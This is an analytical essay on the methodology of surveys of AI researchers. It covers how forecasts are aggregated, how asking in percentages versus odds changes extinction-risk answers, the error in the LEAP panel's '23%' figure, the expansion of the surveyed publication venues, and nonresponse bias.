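The second step, combining the curves, matters more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three people give FAOL a 0%, 5% and 95% chance by 2060. The mean is 33% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar split in the actual FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, with one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. In his rerun of the original method, the averaged FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843, because respondents who think FAOL will take many centuries hold the average down. Grace and colleagues put the 50% date at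 2116, so even rerunning the same method on the same data moved it by six years. Taking the median always gives a narrower range of dates but barely changes the 50% dates. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

Averaging forecasts can also reverse a trend. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from 15 years in 2016 to 5 in 2023, which moved the date from 2031 to 2028. In the averaged forecast, the 10% date moved later, from 2025 to 2027. The average can reach 10% if one respondent in ten is certain that HLMI is about to arrive, even if the others give it no chance, so the early part of the averaged curve reflects the respondents who expect HLMI soonest rather than the typical one.

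AI Impacts also changed how it treats people who write "never", but this can't explain the 13-year shift. In 2022 it replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100,000,000 years. The new rule would distort an ordinary average of the years. In 2023 the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70, and about three people out of nearly 400 writing "never" would be enough to produce that mean. But Grace and colleagues average probabilities rather than years, and a person who answers "never" adds roughly 0% to the forecast for 2047 under either rule. They report that their 2023 results don't depend on the number they chose.

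Adamczewski's largest change is to combine the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which he treats as answers to two versions of one question and weights equally. The combined forecast, using medians and flexible curves, reaches a 20% probability in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He combines them because readers otherwise pick the date they like. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

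That complaint is fair, but 2047 and 2073 are 26 years apart and come from the same survey. The gap is twice the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later waves. If it also adopts his combined date as the headline result without recalculating the earlier waves in the same way, researchers will appear to expect slower progress than they did before.

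### The same risk question about a nearer machine

The value question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, but not when. They have to supply a date themselves, along with a picture of who builds the machine and how it works. AI Impacts can keep the words the same while that picture changes. It has worried about this before: it tightened the definition of HLMI in 2016 partly because it feared that people in earlier surveys had imagined something less capable. (Zhang and colleagues changed the definition again in 2019.)

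Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI has a 10% chance of turning out extremely badly if it arrives before 2050, because nobody will be ready, and a 2% chance if it arrives later. If she puts a 25% chance on the early date, her answer to the value question is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If a year of rapid progress persuades her that the early date is 75% likely, her answer becomes 8%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either kind of HLMI would be. Another researcher's answer might move the other way, because HLMI that arrives soon would probably resemble the chatbots he already uses and doesn't fear. From 2022 to 2023, the mean answer to the value question fell while the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so if nearer dates do make people more worried, something else outweighed that effect.

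The published data could show whether forecast dates affect risk answers. In 2016, respondents answered the timing questions before the value question, and a random half of them got the fixed-probabilities format, which led them to give earlier dates. If picturing HLMI sooner makes it seem more dangerous, that half should also have given higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. With only about 350 answers, the comparison would miss any difference smaller than about ten points in the 10% share. The 2023 wave has enough answers to detect a difference of about four points, if its respondents also answered the timing questions first.

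## Asking for a percentage or for odds

In every wave, AI Impacts has asked researchers to state the risk of catastrophe as a percentage. An experiment with members of the public suggests that a different format can produce answers hundreds of thousands of times lower.

The experiment was a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, the tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues also surveyed 912 college graduates. Most of them were from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute.

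Karger's team first asked the graduates for percentages. The median graduate gave a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause its extinction by then. The 2% lay between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and its experts (3%). In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled wondering whether the team had learned anything by asking the experts.

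The team then went back to the same group with a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | The odds as a percentage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
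| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 0.0000067% | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.0000033% | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which people sometimes quote in arguments about AI, is for extinction from any cause.

### What could have moved the answers

Karger's team changed both the form of the answer and the examples beside it, and they didn't randomly assign people to groups. Everyone had already given a percentage, and some people may have taken a second request, with a list of rare events attached, as a hint that their first answer was too high. The answers shifted enormously, but the experiment can't show which change caused the shift.

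Whether a survey asks for a percentage or for odds could affect the answers a good deal. To enter odds of 1 in 30 million as a percentage, a respondent would have to type 0.0000033. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely will probably type a small whole number instead, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. In daily life, people mostly use percentages for things that might well happen, such as rain or an election win, and use odds like one in a million for lotteries and freak accidents.

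Karger suspects that people often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He told Rodriguez about an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

The examples may have mattered just as much because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability left. They seem to have treated the list as a scale of possible answers. Their choices show that they think AI extinction is very unlikely, but the exact number depends on which events the researchers listed.

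The medians may also make the change look more widespread than it was. Suppose five people first answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 30%. When asked again, the three least worried give odds of 1 in 100 million, 1 in 50 million and 1 in 15 million, and the other two repeat their answers of 10% and 30%. The median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, but the mean falls only from 9.2% to 8%.

### Which format is more accurate

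Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction, so the lower answers could be better or worse than the higher ones. Research on how people read probabilities doesn't settle which are better either. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of such research, people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". If so, people would state a lower probability in odds than in percentages to express the same level of worry. That fits the direction of the result, but it seems very unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference.

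The same review recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. This supports asking for odds, but the review also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which the graduates had to do with their list. An older review, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), describes an experiment in which people understood forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies, contrary to earlier findings.

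Those studies are about how people understand a number that someone else supplies. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt asked people to come up with their own numbers by predicting the results of three economics studies. They randomly varied the reference values that people saw and whether people typed an answer or moved a slider. Neither made much difference, although people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. This is mild evidence against the idea that any number on the page will shift people's answers toward it. But people were forecasting effect sizes, and they may have a better sense of that scale than of chances like one in a million.

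A more relevant test would use rare events with known frequencies. Karger tried such a question on Rodriguez during the interview, asking for the chance that an American's death is due to a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000 for stings. The example raised her guess and made it more accurate. One guess is weak evidence, though, and extinction by AI has no track record, unlike deaths from stings.

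Karger expects that examples spanning the whole range of probabilities would help people forecast rare events, but he told Rodriguez that he didn't yet know. His collaborator Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment on the question. In the first few hundred people's forecasts, some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. As of that September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Their answers might well change less than the public's did, since many of them had already settled on a view.

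### Grace's replies

Grace takes the problem seriously but doubts that it affects her survey much. She gives several reasons in the *FAQ* from AI Impacts.

One is that a researcher who really means 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how rounding would get them to 5. She is willing to accept that many of the zeros and ones stand for probabilities far below 1%, because this wouldn't affect the median. The 2023 results partly support her. The median answer to the value question would still have been 5% if everyone who answered less than that had meant one in a million. But it would have fallen to one in a million if, in addition, slightly more than 8% of all respondents had written 5% and meant one in a million. They could have done this without rounding, because some people may write 5% when it sounds like a suitable number for something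 unlikely, much as 15% apparently did to Khan.

Grace also points out that many researchers gave answers well above 10%. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean. This is a strong argument against shrinking everyone's answer, but a weaker one against the possibility that respondents use the scale differently, with some sincerely seeing a large risk and others writing 5% to avoid ruling anything out. Adamczewski found a comparable split in forecasts of full automation of labor, with one group near 0% and another near 100%. If the risk answers are similar, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more is a safer measure than the median, because fewer of the people who mean "practically never" will have written a number that high.

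She also argues that if the low numbers were what people believed on reflection, she would expect researchers to lower their estimates once they had considered the matter and come across other rare events. But respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. This compares different people, though, and someone who already finds the danger plausible has more reason to think about it. That person is also likely to read other people's percentages along the way, not statistics on rare events such as deaths by lightning. Asking the same researchers before and after they had studied the question would be a better test.

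Grace wrote in October 2025 that, as far as she knew, the effect had been seen only once, and that it was extreme and surprising. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop this large among hundreds of people, so the main doubt is whether other people, given other examples, would react the same way. The follow-up with the shorter list is some evidence that the choice of examples matters, but it came from the same team and the same survey. Grace is right that even if the effect were common, someone would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable.

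AI Impacts could test how researchers react by randomly dividing the people who get extinction question 1 into four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see examples. With as many respondents as in 2023, each group would have about 330 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly eight points in the 10% share. If researchers reacted anything like the public, the difference would be much larger.

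### The 23% from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Percentages can also mislead when readers lose track of what they are percentages of. This happened in November 2025, when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include more than 300 experts on AI, economics and policy.

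One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts to predict the result of a vote: "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened? The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally misreported the average answers as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

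Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked through the mathematics in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

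0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scores answers by squared error, which makes this average the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither of these answers equals 23%. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress a chance of only about 4%. Her answer would equal her probability if she were sure that the whole panel would agree and be right.

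Converting the published figure in this way isn't safe either, because nobody knows how many experts noticed what they were being asked. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of that described the scenarios. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others answered with a plain probability.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. It now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It had already agreed to make clear that the chosen scenario would only be the best match of the three. The institute stands by the design because it can check a prediction about a vote and reward people for accuracy, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also argues that the error has little effect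 on the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that only one of 18 questions is at issue. To fix the problem, titotal proposes asking for the plain probability as well, which seems sensible. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the "23% chance" in a blog post that December.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The institute says it is testing LEAP for framing effects and will publish the results.

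The panel will answer questions until 2028, so someone may compare the 23% with a later figure. If the institute repeats the question and the answer rises, experts may have come to expect faster progress, or they may just expect their colleagues to be more easily impressed. If the institute asks for a plain probability instead, the figure could change even if the experts' views don't.

### What a constant format protects

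AI Impacts has not switched between percentages and odds in its risk questions. If asking for percentages inflates the answers, it has presumably done so in every wave, so comparisons between waves can still be sound even if 5% is far more than the typical researcher believes.

The format could hide a trend, though. A researcher whose estimate rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has become a hundred times more worried, but will probably type 0 both times. The way people use percentages can also change while the questionnaire stays the same. By 2023, interviewers were asking public figures for their probability of doom, and the claim that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more had spread widely before that October's wave. Some respondents may have arrived with 10% already in mind. (If so, it wasn't enough to stop the 10% share from falling that year.)

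Keeping the format constant within ESPAI doesn't make its results comparable with those of a survey that asks for odds. Converting 1 in 30 million into a percentage puts the two results in the same units but can't remove the effect of the format or the examples. In Karger's survey, the same group of people gave both 2% and 1 in 30 million, so even a gap that large between two surveys need not reflect a difference in belief.

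## The move from two publication venues to six

AI Impacts has kept the wording and format of its main risk questions nearly constant, but in 2023 it surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two. On the question about the long-run value of advanced AI, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in the previous survey to 38%. If researchers from the added venues were less worried than the others, the share could have fallen without anybody becoming less worried.

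### How AI Impacts built each list

Each of the first three waves went to people who had published at certain venues the year before. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2022 wave, another team wanted to survey the same authors, so AI Impacts divided them at random between the two projects. This halved the list without biasing the sample.

For 2023, AI Impacts kept all the authors instead of half and added four venues: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). According to the AI Impacts *FAQ*, ICLR has the same standing as NeurIPS and ICML, and JMLR is the top journal in machine learning. People often rank AAAI and IJCAI slightly lower, and both cover a wider range of AI topics.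 The new list therefore included more researchers and more kinds of AI researcher.

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459. About 3,300 authors, or 15% of the original list, therefore never had the chance to answer. The survey's response rate, also 15%, excludes them. The 2,778 respondents make up just under 13% of the full list.

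Many of the missing authors had probably changed jobs since their papers came out. Their absence can't have distorted the results much. If their 10% share were ten points higher or lower than that of authors with working addresses, including them would change the result by only 1.5 points. Some of that error should also cancel when waves are compared, but not all of it, because AI Impacts has varied how it looks for addresses. In 2022, for example, it also used its records from the 2016 survey and those of Zhang and colleagues.

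### What the authors checked

Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues made a difference. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the other 1,375 had published only at the added venues. These counts include 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues report that the NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample. In the earlier preprint, they limited this claim to "where we checked".

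The journal version includes a table that compares forecasts from the original venues and the added ones on 38 milestones: HLMI, FAOL, four occupations and 32 tasks. For 35 of the 38, including HLMI (0.2 years), the dates for a 50% chance were less than 0.6 years apart. The exceptions were telephone banking (1.3 years), beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and FAOL (6.3 years). The table has no standard errors, so these three gaps may be due to chance. Even the FAOL gap is small compared with the 93 years respondents expected that milestone to take, and it could explain very little of the 48-year shift in that forecast between 2022 and 2023.

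But all 38 rows are about timing. No one has published the same venue comparison for the value question or the extinction questions. It is missing from both versions of the paper and from AI Impacts' own pages on the survey.

The *FAQ* says that AI Impacts expanded the pool to six venues and "got similar answers on existential risk", with a page reference to the paper. That page compares 2022 with 2023, not one set of venues with another, though the *FAQ* may give the impression that it compares venues. The two waves could give similar answers even if the venues disagree, because a rise in worry at the old venues could cancel out a lower level of worry at the new ones. The argument is also circular for anyone who wants to track beliefs, because they would be using the similar results to show that the choice of venues didn't matter, and then using that conclusion to show that beliefs were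 similar.

Agreement on timing is only weak evidence of agreement on risk. Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, yet their median answer to the value question was the same 5%. Presumably, groups that agree on timing could likewise differ on risk.

### How different the new authors would have to be

It is still possible to work out how large a difference between venues would be needed to explain the fall. Let a be the 10% share among NeurIPS and ICML authors and b the share among authors who published only at the added venues. If both groups answered the value question at the same rate, the published figure is

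0.58a + 0.42b = 38%

If NeurIPS and ICML authors hadn't changed their views since 2022, a would still be 48%, and b would have to be about 24%. Authors from the added venues would then be half as likely as the others to give an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance.

That is hard to believe, because the two groups agree closely on nearly every milestone. The communities also overlap, since 529 of the 1,895 NeurIPS and ICML authors had also published at one of the added venues that year. The expansion is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole fall.

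The move from two venues to six could explain part of the fall. If the share among the newly included authors was ten points lower than among authors from the original two venues, adding them would have lowered the published figure by 4.2 points, more than two fifths of the fall. Grace and colleagues have enough data to check this. With 2,704 answers to the value question, the standard error of the gap between the two groups would be about 1.9 points, so a ten-point gap would be easy to detect. They have posted the anonymized answers online, and anyone could do the calculation if the file records where each respondent published.

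The simplest correction is to compare the 2022 result with the 2023 answers from NeurIPS and ICML authors alone. This would discard about 1,100 of the 2023 answers but barely reduce precision. The standard error of the change in the 10% share would rise only from 2.3 points to 2.4, because most of the random error comes from the 559 answers in 2022. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't report the 2023 result for this group.

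### The same rule finds different people each year

Restricting the comparison to the original venues applies the same selection rule in both years, but the group of people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML changes. AI Impacts' list of these authors grew about fivefold between the 2016 and 2022 waves, to roughly 8,500. If they were as likely as the other authors to open the 2023 survey, they made up about 10,700 of the working addresses that year.

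A group that grows this fast consists largely of newcomers. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started in 2018 or later, and few of them could have been on the list for the 2016 wave. The list is also drawn from a single year of publications, so it includes a student who co-authored one paper that year and leaves out a researcher who happened not to publish.

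This matters for the trend only if newcomers and veterans hold different views, and in 2023 they did differ a little. These are the shares of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance:

| Respondents in 2023 | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 5 or more years in their field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years | 48.0% |

If about half of respondents had been in their field for five years or more, the share among the rest must have been about 61%, seven points higher. If the proportion of newcomers in the sample rose from 40% to 50% between two waves, the overall share would rise by a tenth of seven points, or 0.7 points. So even rapid turnover would make little difference over a year or two, and if the proportion of newcomers was rising, it would have made the field look more worried in 2023, not less. The effect could be bigger over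 a longer period, but nobody knows whether newcomers in 2016 also worried more than veterans did.

### Where researchers studied

The mix of countries may change as well. Grace and colleagues asked respondents where they had taken their undergraduate degree. Among the 1,609 people in their regional comparison of HLMI forecasts in 2023, 39% had studied in Asia, 31% in Europe, 26% in North America and 4% elsewhere. They don't report how the regional makeup of the invitation lists has changed since 2015, so the size of any shift is unknown. (The Asian share of the 2023 list was probably a little higher than 39%, because people in Asia were less likely to reply.)

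Answers differed by region. In all three waves from 2016 to 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. On the extinction questions in 2023, the median answer was 10% for Asia and 5% for both North America and Europe.

Those medians make researchers from Asia look twice as worried, but the real difference could be much smaller. Many respondents answered exactly 5% or 10%, so the share answering 10% could differ between the two groups by a few percentage points or by thirty.

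A change in the mix of respondents can change a survey's result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that, in both of two waves, 50% of researchers educated in Asia and 38% of all others give extinction at least a 10% chance. If the proportion of respondents educated in Asia rose from 30% to 45%, the overall share giving that answer would rise from 41.6% to 43.4%.

| Hypothetical group | Gives at least 10% | Part of first wave | Part of second wave |
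|---|---|---|---|
| Educated in Asia | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Educated elsewhere | 38% | 70% | 55% |
| **Overall 10% share** | | **41.6%** | **43.4%** |

The overall share rises by 1.8 points, which is the change in the mix (0.15) multiplied by the gap between the groups (12 points). The same calculation works for any two groups.

In most comparisons, a shift of 1.8 points would be too small to distinguish from random error. But if the overall share had started at 49%, the same shift would probably have doubled the median from 5% to 10%.

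Regional mix is a poor explanation for the fall in 2023, though. With a regional gap of 12 points, the proportion educated in Asia would have to drop by 83 percentage points to lower the 10% share by ten points. If the added venues or the growth of the field brought in more researchers from Asia, the answers to the extinction questions should have risen. A changing mix matters more for small differences between waves and for comparisons over many years.

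The move to six venues could also have affected the timing forecasts, but again not by much. If people educated in Asia expect HLMI 11 years earlier and their share of the sample grows by 15 percentage points, the average date becomes about a year and a half earlier. The forecast actually moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

Survey researchers can remove this kind of effect by reweighting, which means counting some answers more heavily than others so that each wave has the same mix of groups. The reweighted share is

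w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the share within one group in the current wave and each w is that group's part of the sample in some base year. In the example, each answer from a researcher educated in Asia would count as two thirds of an answer in the second wave (30/45), and each of the other answers would count as about 1.27 (70/55). The result is 41.6%, the same as in the first wave, which is correct because nobody changed their mind. Leaving out the authors from the added venues is an extreme form of the same thing, with a weight of zero for everyone who published only there.

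Reweighting can correct only for characteristics the surveyors recorded in both waves. Weights based on region won't correct for a change in the mix of countries within Asia, or for theorists being replaced by people who build chatbots. Weights also can't fix a difference between the people in a group who reply and those who don't. If the only European researchers who answer are the concerned ones, counting their answers more heavily makes the error worse. Using many characteristics at once also splits the sample into small groups, where a few people with large weights can move the result.

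Whether to reweight also depends on the question. If the field has more researchers from Asia than it used to, the unweighted 43.4% is the better estimate of what the field now believes, and reweighting would hide a real change. Someone who wants to know whether the arrival of ChatGPT changed researchers' minds should hold the mix of respondents fixed. The added venues are different, because AAAI and IJCAI authors were already AI researchers in 2022. Any effect of including them in 2023 comes from the longer list of venues rather than a change in the field.

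The strictest way to hold the mix of respondents fixed is to survey the same people again. AI Impacts set up a panel to do this in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues, and gave those who took part the questions they had answered before. But fewer than 900 people were eligible, and AI Impacts' report on the 2022 wave includes no results from the panel. Even a perfect panel would leave out everyone who entered the field later, who made up a large part of it by 2023.

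## Who answers the invitation and who does not

Even if AI Impacts invited the same list of authors each time, only a small share would respond. In 2023, about 15,700 of the researchers it reached answered no questions. Critics often treat this as proof that the results are biased.

It isn't proof. If people decided at random whether to reply, the 15% who did would be a fair sample of the rest, and 2,778 people would be plenty. The result is wrong only if those who reply hold different views from those who don't. For the share of researchers who hold some view,

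error = (proportion who don't reply) × (share among respondents − share among nonrespondents)

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. About 85% of the researchers invited did not respond. If 33% of these nonrespondents would have given that answer, the published figure is about 4 points too high (0.85 × 5). If 38% of them would have, nonresponse causes no error, however many people did not respond.

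A low response rate leaves room for larger errors. The respondents who gave at least 10% make up only about 6% of everyone contacted, so the true share could in principle be anything from 6% to 91%. At a response rate of 60%, the same calculation gives 23% to 63%. Commenting on Grace's Effective Altruism Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a user called lilly pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and argued that nobody can rule out bias at 15%. She is right, but this does not show that the results are biased.

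Robert Groves (2006) reviewed household surveys for which researchers had some independent information about the nonrespondents, and found that the response rate was a poor guide to the size of the error from nonresponse. He and Emilia Peytcheva came to a similar conclusion in 2008 from 59 studies. The error also varied a lot between questions in the same survey. A person's reasons for replying may be related to one answer and not to another, so AI Impacts' forecasts of when robots will fold laundry could be almost free of bias while its risk figures are badly off.

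A 15% response rate is normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and surveys sent to over 20,000 people could expect about 10%. Another survey of AI researchers, in 2025, got 4%. This shows that AI Impacts did a decent job of recruiting, but it does little to rule out bias, because surveys with typical response rates can be biased too.

### How AI Impacts recruits respondents

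AI Impacts has varied its emails and the payment it offers from wave to wave.

In 2022, Grace sent small batches of invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She reports in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9%. Several reminders later raised the survey's rate to about 17%. She warns that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. Similar response rates also don't show that the same kinds of people replied, since a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

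In 2023, AI Impacts tested payment more carefully. It put its 20,066 addresses in random order and, on 11 October, invited the first 1,003 people with an offer of $50 and the next 1,003 with no offer of payment. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts decided to offer $50 to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. Depending on their country, people could take the money as a gift card or a prepaid card, or give it to one of 15 charities.

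Everyone else got an advance notice, an invitation a few days later on 15 October, and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. The questions took a median of about 16 minutes, so the reward was generous for a student but probably less tempting for someone at a large technology company.

The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. This matters more than the money, since people can't avoid a survey because of its extinction questions if they don't know it has any. Some recipients could still have known, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier waves, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to have heard of the survey. Grace argues that the linked pages don't put extinction in the foreground. One of them was AI Impacts' page on the 2022 wave, which gives the 5% median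 for an extremely bad outcome in the second item of its summary of results. Recipients could have found it in a minute, but most probably didn't look.

### How respondents differ from nonrespondents

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up public information about them. Some groups replied less than others:

| Group | How common among respondents, or how likely to reply | Compared with |
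|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | nonrespondents |
| Women | 66% | nonrespondents |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | everyone contacted |
| People in Asia | 84% | everyone contacted |

Comparing respondents with nonrespondents gives similar numbers to comparing them with everyone contacted, because most of the people contacted did not respond. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues gave the 66% figure for women as a comparison with everyone contacted.

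Earlier surveys show much the same pattern. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 nonrespondents. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of nonrespondents. Respondents had worked in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for nonrespondents, and had fewer citations. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents had weaker citation records, and that they were more likely to work at universities. The surveys have therefore consistently underrepresented senior researchers, and at least the two later ones also underrepresented industry.

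These gaps probably don't distort the risk figures much. In 2023, 59% of authors with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, so more replies from highly cited authors would hardly change the result. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Even if the share of women giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance were 20 points below men's, including the women who didn't respond would change the overall figure by less than one point.

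The low response from Asia instead lowers the reported figure, because respondents who had studied there gave higher answers to the extinction questions. If their 10% share were 12 points above everyone else's, including them in full proportion would raise the overall share by about one point. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia, though their 10% shares may still differ.

But Grace and colleagues couldn't look up invitees' views about extinction, the characteristic that matters most. Two postdocs in the same department can have the same number of citations and opposite views about extinction. If the worried one replies and the other doesn't, a comparison of demographics won't reveal the bias.

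The direct remedy is to follow up with the people who didn't answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this after the survey they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. One invited researcher had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen nonrespondents, urging them to reply, and three did. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, the opposite of what critics had feared. But three answers are too few to show what nonrespondents believe, and the 25 who still didn't reply may have the strongest objections.

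### Researchers who stay away because of their views

Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because many of them were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He liked some of the questions, but he thought the survey was about how much people should worry, when the field needed a careful analysis of each risk.

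Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, gave a different reason in the same article. She doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that respondents to surveys like this one are mostly people with fewer emails to answer and people who are keen to be heard. Having more people with fewer emails would make the sample more junior, and the comparison with nonrespondents supports this. Having more people who are keen to be heard is a bigger problem for the risk figures if people who fear a catastrophe are keener to be heard than others.

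Nobody knows how many researchers share Dietterich's reason. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of them wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention for present-day problems. Grace takes this as a hint that something like 10% of nonrespondents might stay away because of their opinions. She doubts the real number is that high, and expects the effect on the results to be small even if it is.

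A rough calculation supports her. Suppose that 10% of the nonrespondents in 2023 refused on principle, that none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome even a 5% chance, and that the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. Across the whole list, the share giving such an outcome at least a 10% chance would then be 35% instead of 38%, and the median would still be 5%. The median would fall below 5% only if about 16% of nonrespondents were sceptics of this kind. Two out of twelve is 17%, so the 2024 replies can't rule this out, but the scenario assumes that every refuser would have given a very low number.

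Grace has another reason to doubt that many sceptics stay away. If people often avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, she argues, others should have quit when they reached those questions. Only 5% of respondents quit in 2023, though the argument is weaker for 2022, when 27% did. In her worst case for the extinction questions, the least worried 5% of respondents quit early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question, but the median is still 5%.

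This is good evidence that quitting partway didn't distort the 2023 answers, but weaker evidence about people who never started. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 at the end has a reason to put up with a question they dislike, which someone who hasn't yet opened the email lacks.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. Grace considers any bias from them small because they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction. The bias probably is small. But if all 492 had left in disapproval and would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would have lowered the share who gave it at least a 10% chance to 32%, and the share who gave it at least a 5% chance to 49%. The median would then have been just below 5%.

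### Answers from people who had thought little about the subject

Sceptics may stay away, and researchers who already fear a catastrophe may be especially eager to take part. Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably overrepresented, since some of them write to check that their colleagues have been invited, but she argues that there are too few of them to matter.

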